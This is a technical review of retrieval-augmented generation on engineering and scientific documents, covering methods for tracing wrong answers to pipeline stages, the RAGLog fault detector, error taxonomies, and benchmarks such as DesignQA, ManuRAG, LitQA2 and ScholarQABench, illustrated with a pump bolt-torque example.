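Better search tools found more relevant passages, but the irrelevant passages they returned were also more distracting. An experiment that improves retrieval but keeps the same easily ignored irrelevant passages would miss this effect. The models tested were small or from 2024, so the exact losses may differ for newer models, but any search that ranks by similarity will tend to return irrelevant passages that closely resemble relevant ones.

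When researchers clean their test sets, they remove some of the hardest cases for technical collections. Luo and colleagues rejected any similar document that shared 45% or more of its vocabulary with the source, or that appeared to contain the answer. This rule keeps the comparison fair, but it would exclude most superseded manuals, which repeat nearly every sentence of the current one. A real search for the bolt torque could return both revisions and the manual for P-204A but miss the asset record, which ranks eleventh, just below the cut-off.

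## Studies that trace wrong answers to a pipeline stage

Researchers running an experiment know which passage they changed, but when a pipeline in use gives a wrong torque, someone has to work backwards from the answer to find the cause. Suppose the search ranks the asset record for pump P-204B eleventh, and the reranker passes only ten chunks to the generator. Without that record, the generator gives the torque for a cool pump with dry threads, 95 N·m, instead of the correct 76.5 N·m.

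### Ways to find the faulty stage

An engineer can inspect the logs, which record what each stage received and returned. The usual method is to list the evidence that the question needs and follow each piece through the pipeline:

| Evidence | In the search results? | Passed to the generator? | Used in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 7.3.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table 12 with its footnote | Yes | Yes | In part |
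| Asset record | Yes, in 11th place | No | No |

The reranker is at fault because it dropped the asset record. The generator is also at fault because it assumed a temperature and a thread condition instead of reporting them as missing. The logs don't show whether restoring the record would have fixed the answer.

To test that, the engineer can replace one stage's output with a correct version and rerun the later stages. If adding the asset record changes the answer to 76.5 N·m, the reranker's mistake was enough to explain the error. If the new answer is 85 N·m, the generator also failed to use the footnote, and the engineer has to fix both stages.

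Loison and colleagues replaced the retrieved page images they gave Gemini 3 Pro with exactly the right pages. This removed only about 23% of the model's errors.

Fault injection works forward from a faulty stage to the answer. Researchers take a question that the pipeline handles well, damage the input or output of one stage, and let the rest run normally. They know where the error started, but the faults they choose may not resemble natural ones.

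### Faults in 1,500 ordinary runs

*From Logs to Faults* combines log inspection with fault injection. The researchers ran five open-source pipelines (RAGFlow, LightRAG, Quivr, Onyx and Verba) on the same 300 test questions. A third came from DragonBall, a set of generated documents about finance, law and medicine. The rest were real Google and Bing searches, paired with Wikipedia articles and web passages. The study covers up to five stages per pipeline: a rewriter that rephrases the question, an embedder, a retriever, a reranker and a generator.

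At least one stage was faulty in 551 of the 1,500 runs (37%), and 202 of those runs still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator, 97 from runs with a fault only in the generator, and eight from runs with no faulty stage. The paper describes the 252 wrong answers as caused by the earlier stages, but the labels show only that a fault was present.

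The paper illustrates a hidden fault with the question "What does GDPR stand for?" The retriever misses the definition, but the generator can still answer correctly from its training data. The same fault would matter for a question about a pump documented only in private files, which the training data probably doesn't cover.

Most of the hidden faults were probably not of this kind, though. The stages before the generator had 341 faults, at least 252 of them in the 252 cases with wrong answers. That leaves at most 89 correct answers with an earlier fault, so in at least 113 of the 202 cases the only fault was in the generator. A typical example would be a correct answer with an unsupported detail added. Some of these details may be harmless. When the researchers reviewed 64 such cases in their training data, they withdrew 19 of the fault labels, but they didn't review the test labels in the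 same way.

The labels came from two LLM judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which were given the reference answer and its evidence. The judges recorded findings, such as which of the needed facts were in the retrieved chunks, and fixed rules turned these findings into labels. Claude Opus 5.5 decided the 367 of 1,500 runs on which the judges disagreed. The judges' agreement was fairly good overall (κ of 0.72) but weak for the rewriter (0.47) and the embedder (0.27). Nobody compared the test labels with independent human labels.

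One rule counts the retriever as faulty if none of the retrieved chunks contains information needed for the answer. Read literally, it would not count a search that finds a table but misses its footnote, even if the answer needs both, so it may undercount the faults that matter most for technical documents. The collections were also small, with 108 to 200 documents each, so a large plant archive would probably produce more retrieval faults.

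### Which injected faults reach the answer

For the injection test, the researchers used only questions that a pipeline had first handled without any fault. The final set has 480 runs, 30 for each of 16 combinations of pipeline and stage. The last column counts wrong answers only among runs in which the judges confirmed a fault at the targeted stage:

| Stage | Injected change | Runs | Confirmed faults | Wrong answers |
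|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Wrong year added, name swapped or detail dropped | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | Question cut in half or main name misspelt | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | Chunks with the evidence withheld | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | Evidence moved below the cut-off | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | Evidence surrounded by passages about similar things | 150 | 33 | 17 |

Disturbing one stage of a pipeline doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The stage's output may still be good enough, for example because another chunk contains the same fact as the one the reranker dropped, or a later stage may correct the failure. Misspelling the main name in the question led to a wrong answer in only 3 of 74 runs, presumably because the search still found the right passages. When the retriever lost the evidence, later stages very rarely corrected the failure.

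The table understates how often pipelines absorb injected faults, because the researchers gave priority to confirmed faults when they chose the final 480 runs from the 634 they had injected. The judges had confirmed only 23 of the 154 runs left out.

The result for misspelt names is less reassuring for equipment tags. A misspelt company name still resembles the right one, but one wrong letter can turn P-204B into P-204A, which is another real pump. This error is closer to swapping one name for a similar one in the rewriter, which led to a wrong answer in 10 of 16 runs.

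### Detecting faults without a reference answer

The researchers used these runs to build and test RAGLog, a tool that looks for faulty stages in a pipeline's logs. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it can be used on live questions. RAGLog combines simple rules, embedding similarities and five checks by a small language model. One of these checks lists the facts needed to answer a question and follows them from the search results to the answer, much like the pump table above. A statistical model for each stage then uses all the measurements to predict whether that stage is faulty.

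On the ordinary runs, RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty, for an F1 of 0.73. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.58 and 0.52 on the same logs. The scores were much closer on the injected runs, where RAGLog scored 0.84, Claude Code 0.80 and Codex 0.82. RAGLog's score on ordinary runs fell to 0.67 for pipelines that weren't in its training data.

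Some of RAGLog's lead may come from learning how the judges label faults. Its developers trained it on 1,000 other runs, nearly all labeled by the same judging process, while the agents received only the definitions of a fault. The F1 of 0.73 also measures agreement with LLM judges, so it could be higher or lower against human labels.

For everyday monitoring, false alarms may be the main drawback. RAGLog flagged 84% of the runs that contained a fault and 13.6% of those that didn't. In a better pipeline with faults in 100 of 1,000 runs, the same rates would produce 84 correct alarms and about 122 false ones. The checks cost only about half a US cent and take about five seconds per question. For wrong answers with a faulty stage, the earliest stage that RAGLog flagged was the right place to start investigating in 78% of cases.

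RAGLog doesn't support agents that choose and repeat their own searches. In such a system, an engineer needs to know which search failed, and a label like "retrieval" doesn't identify it. *TASR-RAG* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into ordered steps and stores the answer to each one. To find the company behind the database in a NASA planning tool, the system first identifies the database as MySQL and then looks for its developer. If the final answer is wrong, an engineer can check whether the first step found MySQL. The query trees of Xu and colleagues could serve the same purpose, since the result of each smaller question passes up to the one above it. In the pump case, such a record would show an ambient temperature of 35 °C among the earlier results, before the system chose the wrong row of Table 12.

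### Sixteen types of error

RAGLog's fault types build on an earlier classification by Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They began with wrong answers and worked back to the causes. Their pipeline cut documents into fixed-length chunks and used dense retrieval, a reranker and a generator. An LLM judge marked 832 of its 3,108 answers to the English DragonBall questions as wrong. An automatic classifier then assigned each of these to one of 16 types:

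| Stage | Error types, with the number of answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small (0), chunks too large (32), context split between chunks (207) | 29% |
| Retrieval | Needed chunk missed (229), loosely related chunks (33), matching words but not meaning (0) | 31% |
| Reranking | Needed chunk ranked too low (53), irrelevant chunk ranked too high (6) | 7% |
| Generation | Failure to abstain (6), fabrication (34), reliance on training knowledge (4), incomplete answer (17), misinterpretation (178), failure to address the question (14), events in the wrong order (3), numerical error (16) | 33% |

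In one example of split context, a user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the search missed the passage with the answer because the passage called the Philippines only "the country". A search could miss a footnote that says "reduce by 10%" without naming the bolts for the same reason. In one reranking error, the search found a chunk giving a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed the chunk below the cut-off, so the generator couldn't compare the sentence with another defendant's.

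In one failure to abstain, the model answered that a company had raised no money in December 2018, although the documents didn't mention any fundraising by the company that month. In one numerical error, the model wrongly added two figures and reported that a company's liabilities had fallen by $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million.

Fabrication made up only 4% of the errors, and Leung and colleagues suggest that chunking and retrieval may deserve more of the attention that hallucination receives. However, these counts come from a classifier that is not very accurate. The researchers labelled 377 wrong answers by hand with the earliest stage that went wrong, and the classifier chose the same stage for 57.8% of them. Always choosing retrieval would have matched the hand labels for 43%. The classifier's accuracy on the type of error was 40.3%.

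The classifier also tends to attribute too few wrong answers to retrieval and too many to the generator. It works backwards through the pipeline. It assigns an error to the generator if the context contained enough of the needed chunks, and checks earlier stages only if it didn't. Of the hand-labelled answers, people attributed 43% to retrieval and 25% to the generator, while the classifier attributed 34% to retrieval and 32% to the generator. The table above therefore probably understates retrieval's share.

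Leung and colleagues then used the results to improve the pipeline by cutting documents at sentence boundaries, retrieving more chunks and passing more of them to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. This drop is better evidence than the labels that the early stages were causing errors, but it doesn't show which change helped most because the researchers made them all together.

The generator's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54%, although its number of errors rose only from 272 to 288. A team that looked only at the percentages could conclude that the generator had become much worse.

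### Sorting errors by how the answer looks

Some studies sort errors by the form of the wrong answer and never identify a stage. Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *KohakuRAG*, did this with their winning entry in a competition about the energy use of AI. The questions draw on 32 technical documents, and a numerical answer must be within 0.1% of the reference. The researchers ran 41 questions 63 times, using seven models and several settings. Of the 2,583 answers, 641 had some error:

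| Type of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, though the reference gives one | 172 | 26.8% |
| Right value, wrong citation | 151 | 23.6% |
| Wrong value selected | 142 | 22.2% |
| Rounding or calculation | 85 | 13.3% |
| Wrong type, such as a range in place of a number | 78 | 12.2% |
| Unit conversion | 10 | 1.6% |
| Wrong category | 3 | 0.5% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that models handle units well, but their method of classifying errors would miss many unit errors. They count a wrong answer as a unit-conversion error only if it is off by roughly a power of ten, as when a model confuses litres with millions of litres. Confusing N·m with lbf·ft changes a torque by a factor of about 1.36, so they would classify that error as a wrongly selected value.

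Any other error below 10% counts as a rounding or calculation error. If the correct value is 95 N·m, an outdated 90 N·m would fall into that group even if the model copied it exactly. One of the paper's examples has this ambiguity, since a model gave 2.7% when the reference was 2.5%, and the researchers write that it may have read an outdated figure.

The paper describes the missing answers as unnecessary abstentions, made despite sufficient evidence, but the rule doesn't check what the search found. In another test, with only four results per search, letting the system fetch more context and try again raised its overall score from 0.488 to 0.827. This suggests that many abstentions at shallow search depths were retrieval failures. The 641 errors come from 41 questions, so one difficult question could account for up to 63 of them.

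*Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (Palnikov and Gavrilova, 2026) examines answers to questions about Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers. The researchers labelled 100 imperfect answers by hand, 50 from each of two small Llama models they had fine-tuned. They classed 19 as retrieval misses, 24 as incomplete, 4 as claiming too much and 53 as failing to reproduce something exactly, such as a command, a version or a field name.

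An answer entered the sample if its words didn't fully match the reference (an F1 below 1), so some of the 100 may have been acceptable paraphrases, which would lower the share of retrieval misses. With only 100 answers, the share is also uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

### Why the shares disagree

The share of failures that the studies trace to a stage before the generator ranges from 19% to 75%:

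| Source of the labels | Failures examined | Labels per failure | Share before the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Logs to Faults*, LLM judges | 357 wrong answers | One for each faulty stage | 71% |
| Leung and colleagues, people | 377 wrong answers | One stage, the earliest | 75% |
| Leung and colleagues, classifier | 832 wrong answers | One stage | 67% |
| Palnikov and Gavrilova, people | 100 imperfect answers | One type | 19% |

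Yeh and colleagues can't be placed in the table because they didn't record the stage.

The studies' results vary partly because they count different answers as failures. Strict scoring counts small wording errors as failures, and most of those errors occur in the generator. A study of clearly wrong answers will include a larger share of cases in which the generator never received the evidence.

The results also depend on how many labels each wrong answer can get. In the example at the start, both the reranker and the generator made a mistake. A single label would go to the reranker if it marks the earliest fault, or to the generator if it is based only on the answer. The effect can be large. In *From Logs to Faults*, the generator had 329 of the 670 faults (49%) but was the only faulty stage in just 27% of the wrong answers.

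The pipelines and documents also differ. For example, Leung and colleagues found no chunking errors on a second set of questions, because people had already selected self-contained paragraphs for it. A plant can't use these percentages as an estimate for its own system, but it can compare two versions of its pipeline if it keeps the questions and labelling rules the same.

### Faults that begin before the logs

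None of these studies has a category for parsing errors. RAGLog examines only the stages after ingestion. Leung and colleagues include chunking but exclude faults in the document collection. Palnikov and Gavrilova worked with cleaned documentation. Yeh and colleagues parsed PDF files, using font sizes and spacing to find the sections, but a number damaged by the parser would appear in their results as a wrong value or a calculation error.

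Suppose the parser drops the footnote under Table 12. The logs then show that the search found the table and the asset record, the reranker passed them on, and the generator correctly took 85 N·m from them. Nothing in the logs would lead RAGLog to flag a stage. A judge with the original page would see that the footnote was missing from the retrieved chunks and might wrongly attribute the error to the retriever.

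To trace such an error, an engineer has to add columns to the left of the evidence table for the original page, the parsed text and the stored chunk. The footnote would get a "yes" for the page and a "no" for the parsed text. The added columns still wouldn't explain an answer of 90 N·m from the superseded manual, because the page, the text and the chunk all show the same value.

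## Benchmarks built from engineering documents and scientific papers

To estimate how often a pipeline fails on technical material, researchers need many questions with known answers about a fixed set of documents. The answers in engineering benchmarks are mostly exact rules and values, while those in scientific benchmarks are published findings or summaries with citations.

### DesignQA: a rulebook and a racing car

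Doris, Grandi and colleagues (2024), in *DesignQA*, used the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied its CAD models and test data. The benchmark has 1,451 questions of six types:

| Type | Questions | Task | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1,192 | Copy out the rule with a given number | Words shared with the rule (F1) |
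| Compilation | 30 | List all rules on a subject, such as suspension | Rule numbers shared with a reference list (F1) |
| Definition | 31 | Name the part highlighted in pink | Letters shared with the part's name (F1) |
| Presence | 62 | Say whether a named part is visible | Yes or no |
| Dimension | 120 | Say whether a drawing meets a rule about size | Yes or no |
| Functional performance | 16 | Say whether test or simulation results meet a rule | Yes or no |

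A script generated the Retrieval questions, which make up 82% of the set. For most of the others, a member of the racing team, the software company Autodesk or the university research group wrote the question, and the other two groups reviewed it. The reference lists for Compilation contain the rules found by a text search for the subject's name, plus any rules those rules cite. The lists could therefore omit a relevant rule that uses different words.

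The benchmark doesn't mark evidence passages, but most of its questions name the rule they are about. A simple retrieval pipeline still did poorly on them. GPT-4o scored 0.885 on copying out rules when it had the whole rulebook in its context, but only 0.186 with dense retrieval over 250-token chunks, where it often replied that the requested rule was not in the text it had received. Dense retrieval has the same trouble with rule numbers such as V.3.2.4 as it does with pump tags.

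To separate search from reading, Doris and colleagues also gave one model, LLaVA-1.5, short extracts that were certain to contain relevant text. Its score for copying rules rose from 0.112 to 0.699, but its accuracy on drawings rose only from 0.408 to 0.482. LLaVA-1.5 was a weak model even in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models read drawings, but it does show that perfect retrieval isn't enough for questions about them.

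### A question that needs both a rule and a drawing

Rule V.1.2 requires a wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, of at least 1,525 mm. In an invented Dimension question, the model receives the rulebook and a side view of the car and must determine whether the design complies with V.1.2. The drawing shows 800 mm from the front axle to the roll hoop behind the driver and 740 mm from there to the rear axle. These add up to a wheelbase of 1,540 mm, so the correct answer is yes.

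The model has to get the limit from the rulebook and the car's size from the drawing. It also has to recognise the axles and add the two dimensions. GPT-4o made mistakes at each of these steps on the real questions. It used one dimension when it needed two, matched dimensions to the wrong parts, read 0.9 as 9 and cited the wrong rule. On the invented question, a model that used only the 800 mm would wrongly answer no.

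If the car were too short, the same mistake would produce the right answer. The benchmark therefore also requires an explanation, but scores it mainly by its similarity to a human-written one. Gemini 1.0 had the best or joint-best scores for shared wording, probably because its explanations were short like the human ones, but its yes-or-no accuracy on drawings was only 0.525.

The Dimension scores also need a different baseline from the published one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For each of 20 rules, the researchers made a compliant drawing with printed dimensions, a non-compliant one with printed dimensions, and a compliant one with only a scale bar. They used all 60 drawings twice, the second time with the relevant parts highlighted. The correct answer is therefore yes for 80 of the 120 questions, and a model that always said yes would score 0.667. GPT-4o with dense retrieval scored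 0.675, which is barely higher.

### MCERF: page images and routing

Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MCERF*, replaced the text search with ColPali's search of page images. They tested this system with GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, and with the newer GPT-5-mini. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Type | GPT-4o, dense text retrieval | GPT-4o, MCERF | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-5-mini, no rulebook | GPT-5-mini, basic MCERF | GPT-5-mini, best MCERF variant |
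|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Compilation | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Definition | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Presence | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dimension | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Functional performance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The first three columns use the same model, so comparing them is the fairest test of the new search. It helped a lot with copying out rules, somewhat with drawings and very little elsewhere. GPT-4o still averaged higher when given the whole rulebook (0.72, compared with 0.64 for MCERF), although Doris and colleagues found that supplying it cost more than ten times as much as retrieval.

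The column without the rulebook also shows which questions depend on retrieval. GPT-5-mini could recite hardly any rules from memory, so its high Retrieval score with MCERF must come from the retrieved pages. But it named highlighted parts better without the rulebook than GPT-4o did with it, so Definition and Presence questions mostly test how well a model reads images of a car and reveal little about retrieval.

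The best variant depended on the type of question. For copying rules, it was a hybrid that used a small model to pick out the key terms and BM25 to search for them alongside ColPali. For drawings and test results, the best variant cut the question's image into four overlapping quarters, enlarged them and had a model describe them in text before answering. Longer reasoning did best on naming and spotting parts. Another variant ran the whole pipeline five times and had a model merge the answers, but it only tied with the basic system on Compilation and used far more tokens.

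Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues built two routers to choose among the variants. One takes a majority vote over up to 20 questions of a type and uses the winning variant for every question of that type. It chose the best variant each time, for an average score of 0.793. Picking the best simple pipeline for each type gives 0.598, and the paper's headline gain of 32.6% is measured against that score. However, the researchers chose which variants to offer the router after seeing results on the same benchmark.

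The other router decides question by question, as a help desk would have to. It averaged about 0.70, below the basic system's 0.75 without routing. Routing therefore helped when the questions were already sorted by type, but a plant's technicians won't sort their questions before asking them.

Some of the remaining errors come from the scoring. On Compilation, a model that listed F.11.2.1.a, b and c lost marks because the reference list had only their parent, F.11.2.1. It is more worrying that GPT-5-mini nearly always named a part, while the older GPT-4o sometimes answered that it couldn't identify one. This raised GPT-5-mini's score, since the benchmark gives no credit for declining.

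### Manufacturing and other engineering subjects

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ManuRAG*, took 1,515 questions and their official solutions from a standard textbook, *Fundamentals of Modern Manufacturing*. The pipelines search the textbook itself, with the solutions removed. There are 309 calculations, 471 multiple-choice questions and 735 review questions. The researchers removed or shortened very long ones. GPT-4 scores each answer by splitting it into claims and comparing them with the solution, and nobody marked which pages hold the evidence. These are the scores for factual correctness, in per cent, all with GPT-4o writing the answers:

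| Method | Calculations | Multiple choice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, plain question | 49.9 | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| No retrieval, told to reason step by step | 56.2 | 78.6 | 40.5 |
| Retrieval from raw text | 59.5 | 85.2 | 45.5 |
| Retrieval with figures and tables described in text | 62.0 | 87.6 | 45.8 |

The score rose from 7.0 to 78.6 without any new information, probably because the plain prompt produced answers in a form that the scoring couldn't match. The second row is therefore the better baseline. Over that baseline, retrieval from raw text added between 3 and 7 points, and describing the figures and tables added at most 2.5 more.

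GPT-4o could answer many questions about this material without retrieval. The plain pipeline scored 85.2 on the multiple-choice questions, even though the text it retrieved supported only about a third of the claims in the official solutions. A good score on a widely used textbook is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline will work well on a private manual.

Li and colleagues also tested versions that passed the original pictures to GPT-4o. These did worse overall, and one that searched pictures by their embeddings scored 19.1 on calculations. These results seem to contradict the good results for page images in MCERF, and one likely reason is the search model. ManuRAG used CLIP, which makes a single embedding for a whole picture and so loses most of the detail. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues put CLIP in front of ColPali to save time, accuracy on Functional performance fell from 0.75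 to 0.56 because CLIP had discarded pages needed to answer the questions.

Tests described earlier cover other engineering documents: 5G specifications (Manvattira and colleagues), the United States road-sign manual (Azad and colleagues), and an industrial maintenance collection (Loison and colleagues). Unlike DesignQA and ManuRAG, the maintenance collection has its evidence marked.

### LitQA2 and the option to decline

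In science, a system often has to search the whole published literature, and finding the right paper is a large part of the task. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, built LitQA2 to test this. Experts wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure intermediate findings in recent papers. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The researchers dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Each question includes its source paper's identifier, so software can check whether a system cited the right paper, but not whether it found the right passage.

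Every question also includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question", and some questions have no answer by design. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Precision is the share answered correctly among only the questions the system attempted, like the selective accuracy of Joren and colleagues.

The same researchers built PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers. It searches for papers by keyword, ranks their chunks by embedding and has a language model summarise and score each chunk for the question. It can then follow citations to further papers, search again or answer. PaperQA2 reached 66.0% accuracy and 85.2% precision. Nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science averaged 67.7% accuracy and 73.8% precision on subsets of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools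 and were paid according to their results.

PaperQA2 was therefore no better than the experts at finding answers, but it gave fewer wrong ones. It declined 21.9% of the questions, while the experts' two scores imply that they declined about 8%. Out of 100 questions, PaperQA2 would give roughly 12 wrong answers and the experts 24. Neither score shows how many of the refusals were justified, so a plant using this kind of test would need separate results for the unanswerable questions.

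Better parsing and larger chunks made no significant difference on LitQA2. Skarlinski and colleagues think this is because one passage from the body of a paper is often enough to answer a question. When they used the same system to write articles about genes, they observed informally that good parsing was crucial for data in tables. LitQA2 is therefore a poor test of ingestion, because a pipeline that loses every table footnote might still do well on it.

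The conditions for testing on LitQA2 have changed over time. According to *Aviary* (2024), 199 of its questions are public and 49 are held back. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test in which models could use PaperQA2, but with a library that contained only the benchmark's own papers. The tool raised scores greatly, and LitQA2 with tools was the only test in the report on which the models were not below human experts. Finding a paper in that library is much easier than in the whole literature, so the scores can't be compared directly with the original 66.0%.

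### LABBench2: the answer is in a figure or table

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces LitQA2 with LitQA3, a set of 168 questions for which the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing one. LitQA3 is part of a larger biology benchmark of about 1,900 tasks, which includes new questions about 101 figures and 100 tables. Experts who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote these questions, and other experts reviewed them over several rounds. A question about a figure had to be impossible to answer from the paper's text.

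Each question about a figure or table comes in three versions. In the first, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the full PDF and has to find the figure or table. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. Comparing the three versions separates errors in reading the figure or table, locating it and finding the paper, much as the tests with guaranteed context did for DesignQA. The benchmark doesn't need page-level evidence marks for this because each question is tied to one figure or table.

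Among models that had scored near the maximum on parts of the original LAB-Bench, accuracy dropped by 26% to 46% on the new tasks, depending on the model. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to write out answers and work from files or searches. The older multiple-choice scores therefore seem to overstate how well models would perform in real use. The benchmark covers only biology. For chemistry, they point to RxnBench, a 2025 test with questions about reactions based on both text and images from papers.

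### ScholarQABench: summaries with citations

Many scientific questions cannot be answered from a single paper. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScholarQABench to test such questions, including requests to compare methods in a field. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate wrote its 2,967 new questions, which cover computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. The benchmark also adapts three older question sets about single papers.

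For most of the new questions (2,759), the experts wrote only the question, so software can check an answer's citations but not whether its content is right. Another 108 have answers written by experts, who took an average of 56 minutes per answer. The remaining 100, in computer science, each have a scoring guide that lists an average of 4.4 points a good answer must or should include, with supporting quotations. GPT-4 Turbo applies the guide. Those points count for 60% of the score, and general qualities such as length and the use of citations count for the rest.

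OpenScholar is the researchers' own pipeline. It searches 45 million open-access papers, reranks the passages and writes a draft. The model then criticises its draft, searches again if something is missing and checks that claims have citations. These are the results on the 100 computer science questions:

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
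| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar with a trained 8-billion-parameter model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |

Without retrieval, about 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and about 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. OpenScholar's small model invented none, but its citation F1 was 47.9, which means that many of its citations to real papers were still not counted as supporting the text. This is partly because citations are scored one sentence at a time, so a supporting citation in the next sentence doesn't count. The reranker mattered most for this score. Removing it lowered citation F1 to 28.2 and correctness by less than two points.

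Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with PaperQA2 is a little unfair. They had to rebuild its library from open papers, while the original could also use papers behind paywalls.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature* accepted the paper in February 2026, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a post by Ai2, the research institute that helped build the system. By then the computer science questions had developed into a newer set, ScholarQA-CS2, part of the larger benchmark AstaBench.

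### How experts judged the answers

For the 108 questions with expert answers, Asai and colleagues asked 16 scientists to compare each expert answer with one from a model. Nobody judged an answer to their own question. The figures are percentages of comparisons:

| Model answer | Preferred to the expert's | Tie | Expert's preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 |
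| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 |

OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', which could have swayed the judges. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of OpenScholar's answers to about the length of the experts'. The judges still rated the shortened answers equal to or better than the experts' in 75% of cases, nearly the same rate as for the full versions, so length doesn't seem to explain the result.

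Among 59 of the judges' written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The judges spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read the cited papers. Their preference for OpenScholar's answers is good evidence that the answers were broad and useful, but weak evidence that every statement in them was true.

Agreement between the judges was 0.68. If that is the raw share of matching choices, two experts disagreed on almost one comparison in three. An answer's score also depended partly on who wrote the scoring guide. For ten questions, two experts each wrote a guide, and the researchers scored the same answers with both. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, but at only 0.60 when the researchers left out the general qualities that both guides share.

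Skarlinski and colleagues gave experts a narrower task: judging whether each statement had a citation and whether the citation supported it. The statements came from Wikipedia articles on genes and from articles written by PaperQA2, mixed together so that the experts did not know the origin of each one. The experts found that 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements were cited but unsupported, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. About half of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements had faulty reasoning, and most of the others were probably true but had the wrong citation. Checking citations takes longer per statement than choosing a favourite answer, but it can reveal errors that a reader would otherwise overlook.

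DesignQA avoids such disagreements by asking questions whose answers software can check, such as whether a design meets a size limit. However, a model can correctly answer "no" after checking the wrong dimension, a mistake that an expert reading its explanation would probably notice.

### What the two domains leave unchecked

An answer of 85 N·m to the pump question is wrong in an engineering test with one reference value. Under a scoring guide for coverage, the same answer could still earn most of its marks for naming the right clause and table and the operating temperature.

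A thorough answer can therefore score well on a scientific benchmark even if it contains one dangerous value. Engineering benchmarks, by contrast, give no credit for adding that the torque depends on the state of the threads, which a technician would want to know. A benchmark for maintenance questions would need to check that the value and unit are exact, that the answer states the conditions, and that it cites the right revision. None of the benchmarks above combines all of these checks.

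### Weak points in the questions

Language models wrote few of the questions in these sets, an advantage over OHRBench. But experts' questions aren't quite natural either. The biomedical experts in ScholarQABench chose a paper before writing a question about it, so their wording may follow the paper's more closely than a real user's would. Models also had some influence on the scoring guides, because the experts could revise their first drafts after seeing answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o. The researchers found that the guides often required background material, which language models are good at supplying even when the question doesn't need it.

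Answers that a model has already learned in training are a bigger problem, and the simplest way to detect them is to test the model without retrieval. Such tests showed that GPT-5-mini couldn't reproduce the Formula SAE rules and that GPT-4o had learned a good deal of the manufacturing textbook. LitQA2's questions about obscure findings were a good safeguard in 2024, but papers that were recent then may be in the training data of current models. Laurent and colleagues wrote mostly new questions for LitQA3. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) goes further by drawing new tasks from recent papers and having the system write a paper's related work section.

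Small samples make several of the reported gains uncertain. On DesignQA's Functional performance questions, the difference between 0.75 and 0.94 is three answers out of 16, and Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues ran each configuration once. A 95% confidence interval for 15 correct answers out of 16 is about 72% to 99%. The loss from adding CLIP was also three answers. The 120 questions about drawings are a larger sample, but they test only 20 rules on one car, and a model that misunderstands one rule can get six questions wrong. The 1,192 Retrieval questions are a large enough sample, but they all test the same skill on the same rulebook.

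A high score can also come from tuning a system to the benchmark. Skarlinski and colleagues checked for this by writing 101 new questions after most of the engineering work on PaperQA2 was done. The system's accuracy on them was not significantly different from its accuracy on the original 147. The DesignQA studies have no such check. Anyone who builds a test from a plant's own manuals could easily add one by setting aside some of the questions until development ends.

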